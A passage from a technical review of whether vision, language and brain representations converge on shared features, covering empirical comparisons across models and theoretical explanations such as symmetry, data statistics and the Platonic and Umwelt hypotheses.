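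The first two layers transferred from A to B with almost no loss of accuracy. Later layers transferred less well, and the control showed two reasons. In the middle of the network, accuracy fell even when B's own layers were kept and the layers above them were retrained from scratch. Units in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during training, and retraining the upper layers alone did not restore the fit. In the sixth and seventh layers this problem mostly disappeared, and accuracy fell mainly because the features were specific to the categories in A.

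The loss was greater when one half contained natural objects and the other man-made ones. Layers with random, untrained weights did much worse than transferred ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why the early layers transfer.

When features learned on one task transfer successfully to another, this shows that they are good enough for the second task, but not that a network trained on that task would learn the same ones. It could classify equally well with different edge filters. Yosinski and colleagues pointed to more direct evidence for the first layer, where networks trained on different collections of photographs, and even with different objectives, tend to learn filters that look like Gabor functions or patches of colour.

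### Different architectures and objectives

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) searched for units shared by image networks with different architectures and training tasks. Some were convolutional networks and others were transformers, a later architecture that compares all parts of an image with one another. The networks included classifiers, networks trained without labels, a version of CLIP, and generators that produce pictures. Dravid and colleagues generated images, recorded where each unit was active in each image, and kept groups of units whose activity maps matched across all the networks in a comparison.

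They found such groups for a range of visual concepts, which shows that a unit can recur across very different networks. The result does not show how common such units are, because the search was designed to pick out the best matches among many thousands of units and ignored features that no single unit represents.

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner addressed both limitations in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They studied hundreds of thousands of directions in networks with different architectures and tasks, and measured how well the activity of other networks predicted each direction. Many directions were specific to one network. The predictable ones were the most similar to human fMRI responses, and fewer than ten of the most universal directions preserved most of a network's similarity to the brain.

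This may help explain why Conwell and colleagues found similar brain scores for very different networks, but Chen and Bonner did not determine what the shared directions represent.

### A universality score for 162 vision models

That question is the subject of a larger study by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model they took the activity in the layer before the output and calculated the similarity of every pair of images *i* and *j*:

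S_ij = exp(−d_ij²/2σ²)

Here d_ij is the distance between the two activity patterns, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column is a dimension, which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. If the largest weights in a column belong to pictures of dogs, the dimension groups dogs together. The weights refer to the same photographs in every model, so researchers can compare dimensions directly even when the models have different numbers of units.

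For a dimension *w* in one model and *v* in another, the measure of agreement is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

s = (w·v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²)

Suppose the weights for a dog, a wolf, an apple and a car are (3, 2, 0, 0) on a dimension in one model and (2, 2, 1, 0) on the matching dimension in another. The similarity score *s* is then 100/117, or about 0.85. Because no weight is negative, even unrelated dimensions agree somewhat, so Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs to find a chance threshold *a*. The corrected score is (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or zero if *s* is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the corrected score in the example would be about 0.76. An algorithm pairs the dimensions of every two models one to one, and a dimension's universality is its average corrected score over the other 161 models.

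The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model had a median score of 0.84, which is a practical ceiling, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. The true ceiling is probably lower, because these repetitions did not include retraining the model. Most models had both widely shared and nearly unique dimensions.

Mahner and colleagues scored three kinds of control against the trained models:

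| Source of the dimensions | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.196 |
| Networks with random weights | 0.047 |
| Principal components of the raw pixels | 0.031 |
| Random noise | 0.030 |

The dimensions that trained models share are therefore not in the pixels or in the architecture before training. When Mahner and colleagues compared the untrained networks with one another, the average was 0.223. Untrained networks also share dimensions, because they process the same photographs with related architectures, but those dimensions differ from the learned ones.

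### What the shared dimensions represent

To interpret the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative ones and showed volunteers the 64 photographs with the largest weights in each. The volunteers decided whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither.

Nothing in common was found in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a concept, either alone or together with a visual property. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

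The labels were not very consistent. When the researchers split the volunteers for a dimension into two groups, the groups typically chose the same majority label only 57% of the time. But a check without human judges supports the main result. Mahner and colleagues used a language model and a dictionary of related words to try to predict the weights from the meanings of the object names. The more accurate these predictions were, the more universal the dimension tended to be (correlations of 0.62 and 0.68). The accuracy of predictions from simple image statistics, such as contrast and colour, was unrelated to universality.

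These results come from a layer close to the output, where one would expect concepts to matter. Agreement between models was higher in earlier layers, averaging 0.377 near the input and 0.349 in the middle. Each figure compares layers at the same relative depth, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the decline matches what Yosinski and colleagues found with transferred layers. Near the input, the volunteers labelled only 3% of the dimensions as purely conceptual. Universal features are therefore not always concepts, and what the most universal ones represent depends on the layer's depth.

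A dimension's universality was also almost unrelated to its importance to the model, measured by how much removing the dimension changed the model's similarities between images. Much of what a network represents is therefore particular to that network, and people often can't interpret it.

### The link to monkeys and people

Mahner and colleagues also used the dimensions to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen the same object pictures. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (a correlation of 0.74 across models). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted better than the other half. Among untrained networks, universality was almost unrelated to how well they predicted the recordings (a correlation of 0.06).

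The results for human judgements were similar. People saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The universal halves of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the specific halves 37%, while guessing would give 33%. The difference is reliable but small. Unlike in the macaque comparison, untrained networks with more universal dimensions predicted human choices better (0.67), although their accuracy was barely above chance.

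Another research group had given nine models further training to make their similarity judgements more like people's, and this raised universality in eight of them. The result suggests that human judgements have something in common with the dimensions that vision models share, but the set of models studied may contribute to the effect. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most available models are built for tasks that people find useful. Models built for other purposes might share different dimensions.

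### Whether architecture, objective or data explains universality

Since the 162 models differ in many ways at once, Mahner and colleagues also compared smaller sets in which one factor varied and the others stayed nearly constant. The p-values for differences between groups include a correction for multiple comparisons:

| What varied | Models | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 classifiers trained on the same images | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
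| Visual task | 23 networks with the same architecture and images | Large (p < 0.001) |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 networks | Not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Use of captions in training | 9 networks | Not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Larger or smaller ImageNet collection | 12 networks | Not significant (p > 0.99) |
| Collection of captioned images from the web | 7 versions of CLIP | Less variation than in random sets of 7 models (p = 0.009) |

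Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted universality. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for it. The evidence supports this conclusion reasonably well for architecture and for the size of the ImageNet collection. It is weaker for the training objective, because comparisons of nine or ten networks can miss even substantial effects. Among the networks trained without labels, universality differed considerably between training methods, and the difference narrowly missed significance.

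The visual task did matter. The 23 networks in that comparison had learned tasks such as removing noise, estimating depth or naming objects. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional image properties had the least universal ones. The group averages were all low, between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models.

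The content of the training images can matter too. In a separate set of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored slightly above 0.10. The study shows that many combinations of architecture, objective and data lead to the same dimensions, as long as the images are varied and the task requires distinguishing objects.

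### Images and language

All these comparisons involve networks that process images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed much more broadly that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image and text networks, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

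In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models trained only on text. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the ten other captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the share of these neighbours that belong to the same picture–caption pairs. For example, the two models have one neighbour in common if a picture of a lighthouse is among the nearest to a picture of a harbour, and the lighthouse's caption is among the nearest to the harbour's caption.

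Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and the trend was strongest for the more capable vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that the models shared one or two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 for random neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

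They also reported that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Mahner and colleagues found no relation between universality and accuracy on ImageNet. The two studies measured both ability and similarity differently, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the trend evidently depends on the measures used.

### Neighbours without distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison of images and text with 204 pairs of models and corrected for two sources of spurious agreement. First, wider layers raise scores such as CKA even for unrelated data. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 24-layer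 models have 576, so deeper models seem more alike. Both effects tend to inflate the scores of capable models more, because those models tend to be wider and deeper.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the entire search over layers and used the resulting scores as the chance level. After the correction, the correlation of vision-language CKA with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed close to 0.85.

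Two models can place an item's neighbours in the same order but at different distances. Suppose that one model puts a dog at a distance of 1 from a wolf, 2 from a cat and 10 from a car, while another puts it at 1, 5 and 6. The order is the same, but the second model puts the cat almost as far away as the car. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances, they found no agreement after the correction. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are close to one another. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since representations with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

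*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that earlier comparisons changed both the scale and the property being measured, since the local measures recorded which items are related and the global ones recorded how far apart items are. The paper tested both properties at both scales and found that models also converge on relations across the whole set of items, but converge much less on distances. The two groups therefore agree about distances but disagree about whether the shared relations extend beyond immediate neighbours.

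### Larger collections of images

The test by Huh and colleagues used about a thousand pictures, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with up to 15 million. According to *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a blog essay on this debate, agreement between vision and language models on the single nearest neighbour fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 samples to about 0.001 at the largest scale.

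A small collection may contain only two pictures of guitars, so any two models that can recognise guitars will pair them as nearest neighbours. With thousands of guitars, the models must also agree on which one is most similar to a given guitar. The essay reports that agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew, so the measure itself still worked.

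Agreement between the models falls to 0.001 in the large collection, but the agreement expected by chance falls even further, from one in 1,023 to about one in 15 million. The models therefore agree roughly 15,000 times as often as chance in the large collection, compared with about 140 times in the small one. They share information about the pictures, but most of what determines the exact nearest neighbour differs between them.

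A test on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. An item's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category 46% of the time in a vision model and 58% in a language model, but the two models chose the same neighbour only about 11% of the time. Their agreement did not increase as the collection grew, although each model became better at finding neighbours of the right category.

Agreement also fell when each picture had 11 or 12 captions instead of one. A picture can have many accurate captions, and a caption can fit many pictures, so the models' representations may differ even if both are accurate. Image and text models may still share categories, but these results are evidence against the idea that they are close to one common representation.

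### Different people's brains

People who see the same world might represent it with a similar geometry. Researchers usually test this by showing everyone the same pictures and using the matching responses to align their brain data. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) instead aligned fMRI recordings from eight people using only each person's responses to photographs that none of the others had seen. Each person had viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each.

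They first reduced each person's recordings to a smaller set of values that stayed similar when the same photograph appeared again. This step used neither the pictures nor an artificial network trained on pictures. They then divided each person's responses into clusters and compared the distances between the clusters' centres.

In an example with three clusters, one person's distances are 3 between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 6 between A and C. Another person's are 6 between P and Q, 3 between Q and R, and 4 between P and R. The only match that preserves these distances pairs A with Q, B with R and C with P, and finding it doesn't require knowing what any cluster contains. With many clusters and noisy data, an algorithm looks for the best overall match, then finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings one person's responses closest to the other's.

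Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested the result on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used in the alignment. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method identified the other person's response to it 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The correct response had an average rank of 2.7 out of 515. When they used matching pictures to find the rotation instead, the success rate was 88%, so geometry alone was enough to recover most of the correspondence.

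The test is demanding because a rotation preserves every distance, so it cannot stretch one person's data to fit another's. The distances between photographs still differed considerably between people, with a correlation of 0.63. The method also works only if both people see the same general kind of picture, because otherwise the clusters would not correspond. Success does not show that single voxels or neurons in the two brains have the same tuning. The study is good evidence that human visual systems share a geometry, though they also share their anatomy and much of their experience.

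### The same feature across vision, sound and navigation

Edge filters, frequency filters and hexagonal lattices are each evidence that similar features recur within one sense or task. Saying that the same feature appears across vision, sound and navigation would be a stronger claim.

That claim makes little sense for the earliest layers if taken literally, because an edge filter assigns weights to pixels and a sound wave has no pixels. Edge filters and frequency filters share a mathematical form, a wave multiplied by a window function, and a hexagonal lattice is a sum of waves without a window. The similar form may point to a common cause, but it doesn't mean that the filters detect the same thing.

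Concepts are better candidates, since a person can see a dog, hear it bark or read about it. The comparisons of images and text concern this kind of overlap, but they measure how two models arrange a set of items and do not identify particular features. For sound, Jerry Ngo and Yoon Kim (2024) tested language models trained only on text. They fitted a linear map between recordings of objects and the models' representations of the objects' names, and the map also worked to some extent for objects left out of the fitting. This suggests that text and sound models share some relations between objects, although the map was fitted using recordings already paired with names.

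Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence, though only within one brain. In 2009 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some concept cells also respond to a person's spoken name. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues trained rats to raise the pitch of a tone with a joystick and stop in a target range. Neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, and some of the same neurons acted as place cells or grid cells when the rats moved around an arena. Nathaniel Killian and colleagues had already found neurons in the monkey entorhinal cortex in 2012 that fire when the animal looks at points arranged in a lattice.

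These neurons connect navigation with both sound and vision. They belong to brain regions that receive input from several senses, so they show that one circuit uses a similar code for different purposes, but not that separate systems arrived at the code independently. CLIP and Topo-Omni have the same limitation as evidence, because their training combined pictures, text or sound.

A stronger test would train separate networks on pictures, sounds and movement, without any matched examples, and look for a feature that all three share more than they would if the data were shuffled. None of the studies described here did that. The evidence for universality is strongest for early features within one sense and moderate for object categories across vision models. Between images and text, the evidence is mostly limited to similarities in which items are related. There is almost no evidence for a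 single learned feature common to vision, sound and navigation.

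## Explanations of why the same features recur

Researchers have proposed four main causes for recurring features: the statistics of natural signals, the symmetries of the task, a single reality behind all data, and constraints that different systems happen to share. These causes can act together. Mathematicians have proved versions of some of these explanations for simplified models, so the assumptions behind the proofs matter as much as the conclusions.

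### Natural signals and efficient learners

The same features may recur because of the statistics of natural data. Natural images and sounds consist largely of local structures, such as edges and clicks, that are rare at any one place and occur at many sizes. If efficient learners describe such signals with few active units, whatever their exact objective, they should develop localised filters of several sizes.

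Which kind of unit describes a signal with the fewest active units depends on the signal. On a ring of eight pixels, a single bright pixel takes one active unit if each unit represents a pixel, but all five available frequencies if the units represent waves. Stripes that run around the whole ring take only one wave, but most of the pixel units. An edge in a photograph is narrow in one direction and long in the other, so a short wave under a window describes it with fewer active units than either pixels or full waves.

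The main evidence is that objectives with little in common lead to similar filters. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists among these objectives efficient coding, classification, predicting the next video frame, and temporal coherence, which rewards outputs that change slowly. It also cites proofs that a sparse coding model recovers the patterns that generated its data if the data are sparse sums of those patterns.

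The second premise is weaker. A classifier's objective rewards correct labels and has no term for efficiency, so the claim that the classifier learns efficiently is an assumption about what training does.

### Months on a circle

For some words, researchers have derived the learned features from the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple program assigns to words based on how often each pair occurs close together in text. Earlier work had shown that these embeddings consist of the leading eigenvectors of a table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The table's entry for words *i* and *j* is approximately

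M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated.

Suppose each entry in the table for the 12 months depends only on the time between the two months, so January is as closely related to March as June is to August. The table then has the same structure as the covariance matrix of the pixel ring, and its eigenvectors are waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves, a sine and a cosine, places the months on a circle.

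In Wikipedia, the relation between months weakens roughly exponentially with the time between them. For many evenly spaced words, this gives the wave with *n* cycles a year the amplitude

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

up to a common factor, where σ measures how slowly the relation weakens, in units of half a year. If σ is 1, the amplitude is 0.43 for one cycle a year and 0.22 for two. The circle therefore dominates, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Years of history have a beginning and an end, so a similar derivation places them on an open curve. Both predictions match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

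Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table. The months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because the use of many other words also depends on the season. For example, "ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August". The more such words there are, the larger the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the less the circle depends on the 144 deleted entries.

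The derivation assumes that the words are evenly spaced and that relations between them depend only on distance. US states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had to compute the waves for states numerically, and the results matched the models only qualitatively. The theory also gives each word one fixed representation, whereas a language model changes its representation of "May" when the context shows that it means the month. Still, the theory explains why very different language models arrange the months alike, since they all learn from text with similar pairwise statistics.

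### Why a shift-invariant network learns waves

Waves can also come from what a network ignores, whatever the statistics of its data. Marchetti and colleagues proved this for any finite group, meaning a finite set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the shifts of a ring of pixels. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The output stays the same when any transformation in the group acts on the input. This property is called invariance.
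- Transforming the input has the same effect as applying the opposite transformation to the weights.
- Two sets of weights of the same size that compute the same function differ only by a rotation of each unit's weights. For shifts on a ring, this means multiplying all of a unit's weights by one complex number of size 1.
- The weights are not degenerate. On a ring, this only means that no unit has weights that are all zero.

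Under these assumptions, each unit's weights are a harmonic of the group, up to a fixed linear factor. Harmonics of a group generalise sine waves. If the weights are also orthonormal and there are enough units, the weights together form the complete Fourier transform, which expresses any input as a sum of harmonics.

For a ring of *d* pixels, the proof takes a few lines. Let a unit have complex weights w(p) and the output |Σ_p w(p)x(p)|². A complex weight is a compact way to write two ordinary filters, its real and imaginary parts. Because the output ignores shifts, moving the weights one pixel along gives the same function. By the third assumption, the shifted weights must then equal the original ones times some number *c* of size 1:

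w(p + 1) = c w(p)

Each step around the ring multiplies the weight by *c*, and after *d* steps it has to return to its starting value. So c^d = 1, which leaves only c = e^(2πik/d) for a whole number *k*, and

w(p) = w(0) [cos(2πkp/d) + i sin(2πkp/d)]

With four pixels, *k* = 1 and w(0) = 1, the two filters are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), the same pair of waves that PCA found. The output is (x₀ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)², which is 26 for both the input (5, 1, 0, 0) and the shifted input (0, 5, 1, 0). A standard model of complex cells in the visual cortex also squares the outputs of two filters and adds them, so it responds to stripes at any phase.

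The PCA explanation assumes that the data's statistics are the same everywhere on the ring, but this proof doesn't involve data. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of random noise inputs, one a transformed copy of the other. The objective rewarded orthonormal weights and equal outputs for the two inputs. For three groups with six or eight transformations, the learned weights were accurate enough to work out how the transformations combine.

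The theorem describes a network that is already invariant and does not show that training will make a network invariant. It also requires complex weights, which ordinary networks don't have. For a single real filter, *c* could only be 1 or −1, so the only possible patterns would be a constant one and one that alternates in sign. A separate result covers the first layer of a deep network, but it still requires that layer's weights to be complex and mutually orthogonal. Most importantly for vision, the harmonics extend around the whole ring, while a Gabor filter is confined to one place. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover localised filters.

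### Waves that add numbers

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2 if the clock has 12 numbers. Researchers train a network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. Often the network memorises the training sums early but answers the others correctly only much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer trained on this task had learned to represent the numbers as sine waves and add them using trigonometric identities.

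Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a complete solution for a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. On a clock with *P* numbers, a hidden unit of frequency *k* receives *a* and *b* and computes

[cos(2πka/P + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/P + φ₂)]²

Squaring multiplies the two cosines together, and their product contains cos(2πk(a + b)/P + φ₁ + φ₂), a wave that depends on the sum. The unit's weight to each possible answer *q* is cos(2πkq/P + φ₁ + φ₂). Across many units with different phases, the unwanted terms cancel, and the total for answer *q* is proportional to

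Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − q)/P)

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. On a clock with seven numbers, using frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer a total of 1 and each of its neighbours 0.62. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer totals 3 and every other answer totals −0.5.

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, has a shift symmetry, because raising *a* by one and lowering *b* by one leaves the answer unchanged. The theorem in *Harmonics of Learning* doesn't apply directly to networks with real weights, but the waves these networks learn are the harmonics of the clock's shifts. The same waves appear in different architectures, including the recurrent networks in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025). *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports them in networks that grok and in networks that improve steadily.

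*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing that waves solve the task does not explain why training finds them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the phases of two-layer networks become aligned during training, so that the units' combined outputs in effect determine the answer. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that existing theory of phase alignment presupposes that waves are the right description, because it breaks the weights into Fourier waves from the start.

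The exact shape of the waves also varies between networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found that networks with rectifying units learned input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. The main output phase was still approximately the sum of the two input phases. The slowest sine wave in an ideal square wave accounts for 81% of its variance, so these networks share much of the sine-wave solution even though their weights differ.

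### One model of reality

The Platonic hypothesis, that networks converge on a single model of the world, is a more ambitious explanation because it is meant to hold across different senses. Huh and colleagues support it with a mathematical argument about an idealised world and three arguments about training.

The idealised world is a sequence of separate events. Each event produces one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. One network sees only the pictures and another only the captions. Each learns to distinguish pairs that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the product of two items' representations (multiplied unit by unit and summed) approaches, up to a constant,

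log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The circle of months also comes from pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often two things occur together relative to chance. If harbours and lighthouses occur together three times as often as they would by chance, its value is log 3, or about 1.10, in both pictures and captions. The network trained on pictures and the one trained on captions therefore have the same geometry.

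The argument depends on a one-to-one relation between events, pictures and captions. Suppose ferries and canoes are equally common, but ferries occur near harbours four times as often as chance would predict, and canoes only as often as chance would predict. The image network learns the logarithms of these ratios, 1.39 and 0. If the captions call both of them "boat", the text network learns a single value, 0.92, which is the logarithm of the average ratio, 2.5. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found that more detailed captions made language models agree better with vision models, as one would expect if detail brings the relation closer to one-to-one.

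Huh and colleagues' argument from task generality is that every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for networks trained on many tasks, though there may still be more than one. If one task requires an object's shape and another its colour, a layer can store the two in any invertible mixture, because later layers can undo the mixing. Extra tasks therefore determine what information a representation must contain much more than they determine its geometry. They also exclude systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, because shortcuts may work better for those systems.

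The capacity argument holds that if a single best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it. It also assumes that training finds that representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the data passing through the network as well as on the network, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain the agreement. The measurements are mixed too, since Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic rise in CKA with model size after their correction.

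Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which might make them less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. They name weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as one possible source of this bias. However, two networks can compute the same function, and so be equally simple in that respect, while representing the input differently internally.

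*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains share the common representation the hypothesis proposes, larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that combine several kinds of input should match brain recordings better. But the results for vision show that better performance does not reliably bring a better match.

### Perfect agreement in a linear network

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found a setting in which networks agree completely, for a reason that Huh and colleagues did not propose. Their network consists of layers that compute only weighted sums, placed between two fixed matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network:

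f(x) = M_out W_D … W_1 M_in x

Ziyin and Chuang prove that at the solutions training favours, every layer of one such network has the same geometry as every layer of another, apart from overall scale. The two networks may differ in depth, width, starting weights and fixed matrices. They may also receive the data in different forms, provided an invertible matrix converts one form into the other. The result assumes that both learn the same linear target, with random label errors that don't depend on the input.

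Accuracy alone would not produce this agreement. If one layer doubles the strength of a feature and the next halves it, the output is unchanged but the geometry in between is different. Almost all of the perfectly accurate solutions therefore disagree with one another. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step using a small random batch of examples, selects among them. With small but finite steps, it approximately minimises

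average error + η × average ‖∇ℓ‖²

where ∇ℓ contains the slopes of the error for one example. Among equally accurate solutions, it favours the one with the smallest slopes.

Suppose the output must contain a feature at four times its input strength. The first layer multiplies the feature by *s*, and the second multiplies it by 4/*s*. If all variances are 1, the slope term is the sum of *s*², for activity in the hidden layer, and (4/*s*)², for the output's sensitivity to that activity. This sum is 17 when *s* is 1 or 4, but 8 when *s* is 2.

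A second network might receive this one feature ten times as strongly. Its first layer then needs only a tenth of the weight, and the feature again ends up with a strength of 2, apart from a factor common to all features. Weight decay would change this result, because it penalises the weights themselves. In the second network the penalty is (s/10)² + (4/s)², which is smallest when *s* is about 6.3, so the feature no longer has the same strength in both networks. In this model, one of the pressures that Huh and colleagues expected to make networks more alike makes them differ.

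Ziyin and Chuang identify five other ways to break the agreement:

- Infinitely small training steps leave the result dependent on the starting weights.
- Even an invertible transformation of the labels changes the representation.
- Training may stop short of the best solution.
- One network's data may contain features that the other's data lack.
- The shared solution may lie where the error curves too sharply for training to remain stable.

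Ziyin and Chuang's proof does not rely on task generality, capacity or simplicity. Their model is far from a working classifier, which is nonlinear and usually trained with weight decay. If all the layers of a classifier had the same geometry, there would be no progression from edges to objects. Ziyin and Chuang explain that the middle layers of their model do little meaningful computation. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models with the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system that helps physicists build intuition for complicated ones. Used to build intuition, Ziyin and Chuang's model shows that the training procedure alone can make networks learn matching representations.

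### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues doubt that there is a single best representation to converge on. In April 2026 they proposed the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. *Umwelt* is a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it, shaped by what matters to that organism. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet light but not red. The hypothesis is that representations are compromises between constraints. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and energy supply, while a network's are its architecture, data and objective. Under this hypothesis, two systems share features where their constraints overlap and differ systematically elsewhere.

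As evidence, Bosch and colleagues point to differences between species that are clearly adaptations. Mantis shrimps have 16 types of photoreceptor, compared with three in humans. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. People also differ from one another, because learning to read, or long childhood experience with Pokémon, can produce new specialised regions in the visual cortex. Distantly related species can still arrive at the same solution. Photoreceptor systems, for example, evolved independently several times.

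On this view, today's networks agree partly because people build them for human purposes. People take the photographs, name the categories and choose architectures inspired by the brain. Huh and colleagues list the same bias among the limitations of their hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues propose to test this view by training networks on data and goals that are less human, such as smell or echolocation, and seeing where the networks stop agreeing.

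The differences between species are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than Bosch and colleagues suggest. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that perform many tasks, and expect two systems with different information to agree only where that information overlaps. A bee and a person could differ greatly under either hypothesis. Stronger evidence comes from Mahner and colleagues, who found that dimensions unique to one vision model matter about as much to that model as widely shared ones. This is hard to explain if unshared dimensions are only noise.

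One problem with the Umwelt hypothesis is that, unless researchers specify the relevant constraints in advance, they can attribute any shared feature to a shared constraint and any difference to a different one. The hypothesis also has difficulty explaining why many units do not match between retrained copies of a network, which have the same architecture, data and objective. Bosch and colleagues count random starting weights among the causes of systematic differences between networks, but a difference that comes from random weights is hard to describe as an adaptation.

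### Edge filters and grid patterns

The explanations lead to different expectations about which experimental changes should affect the features:

| Explanation | Should matter | Should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Data statistics | Training on images without edges | Switching to another efficient objective |
| Symmetry | Changing which transformations the network must ignore | Replacing photographs with noise |
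| One model of reality | Reducing capacity or the number of tasks | Changing the sense or architecture |
| Overlapping constraints | Changing the senses, goals or energy limits | Enlarging the network under the same constraints |

Data statistics best explain edge filters, which nearly all visual systems learn. They account for the filters' localised shape, which the symmetry theorem does not explain, and for the full-width gratings that Olshausen and Field's method learned from artificial images made of gratings. Convergence through capacity explains edge filters poorly, because AlexNet and even single-layer models already have them. The Umwelt hypothesis, which attributes them to a shared visual environment and limited energy, is close to a more general form of the efficient coding explanation.

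Grid patterns are harder to explain because they depend on the output code, the form in which a network is trained to represent position. Data statistics can explain the networks' sensitivity to this code if the code itself is treated as the data, but recorded place cells lack the statistics needed to produce grids. Symmetry helps to explain why waves appear in an arena where all positions are equivalent. But networks that output coordinates can work without waves in the same arena, so symmetry is not enough.

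Karkada and colleagues suggest that predicting an animal's next position from its past paths would produce waves resembling those in grid-cell firing. These waves would not necessarily combine into a hexagonal pattern, which in the trained networks also required nonnegative activity.

The many networks that track position without grids are evidence against the idea that good performance leads to one representation. Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that their claim concerns systems trained on many tasks, whereas tracking position in an empty box is one narrow task. The result fits the Umwelt hypothesis more easily, since different output codes are different constraints. Dorrell and Whittington's calculations also fit this hypothesis, since the best code changed with the requirements. But the hexagonal lattice follows from their specific assumptions about decoding and firing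 rates, and a square lattice would have fit the Umwelt hypothesis equally well.

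## Why trained networks are harder to analyse than PCA or ICA

The derivations for principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) depend on three things that are missing for a trained classifier: linear features, an objective that refers to those features, and knowledge of which solutions exist.

### No formula for the weights

The difficulty appears even in a tiny network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, without rectification. Suppose it should reproduce its input. The output is w₂w₁x, so for x = 1 the error is

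(1 − w₁w₂)²

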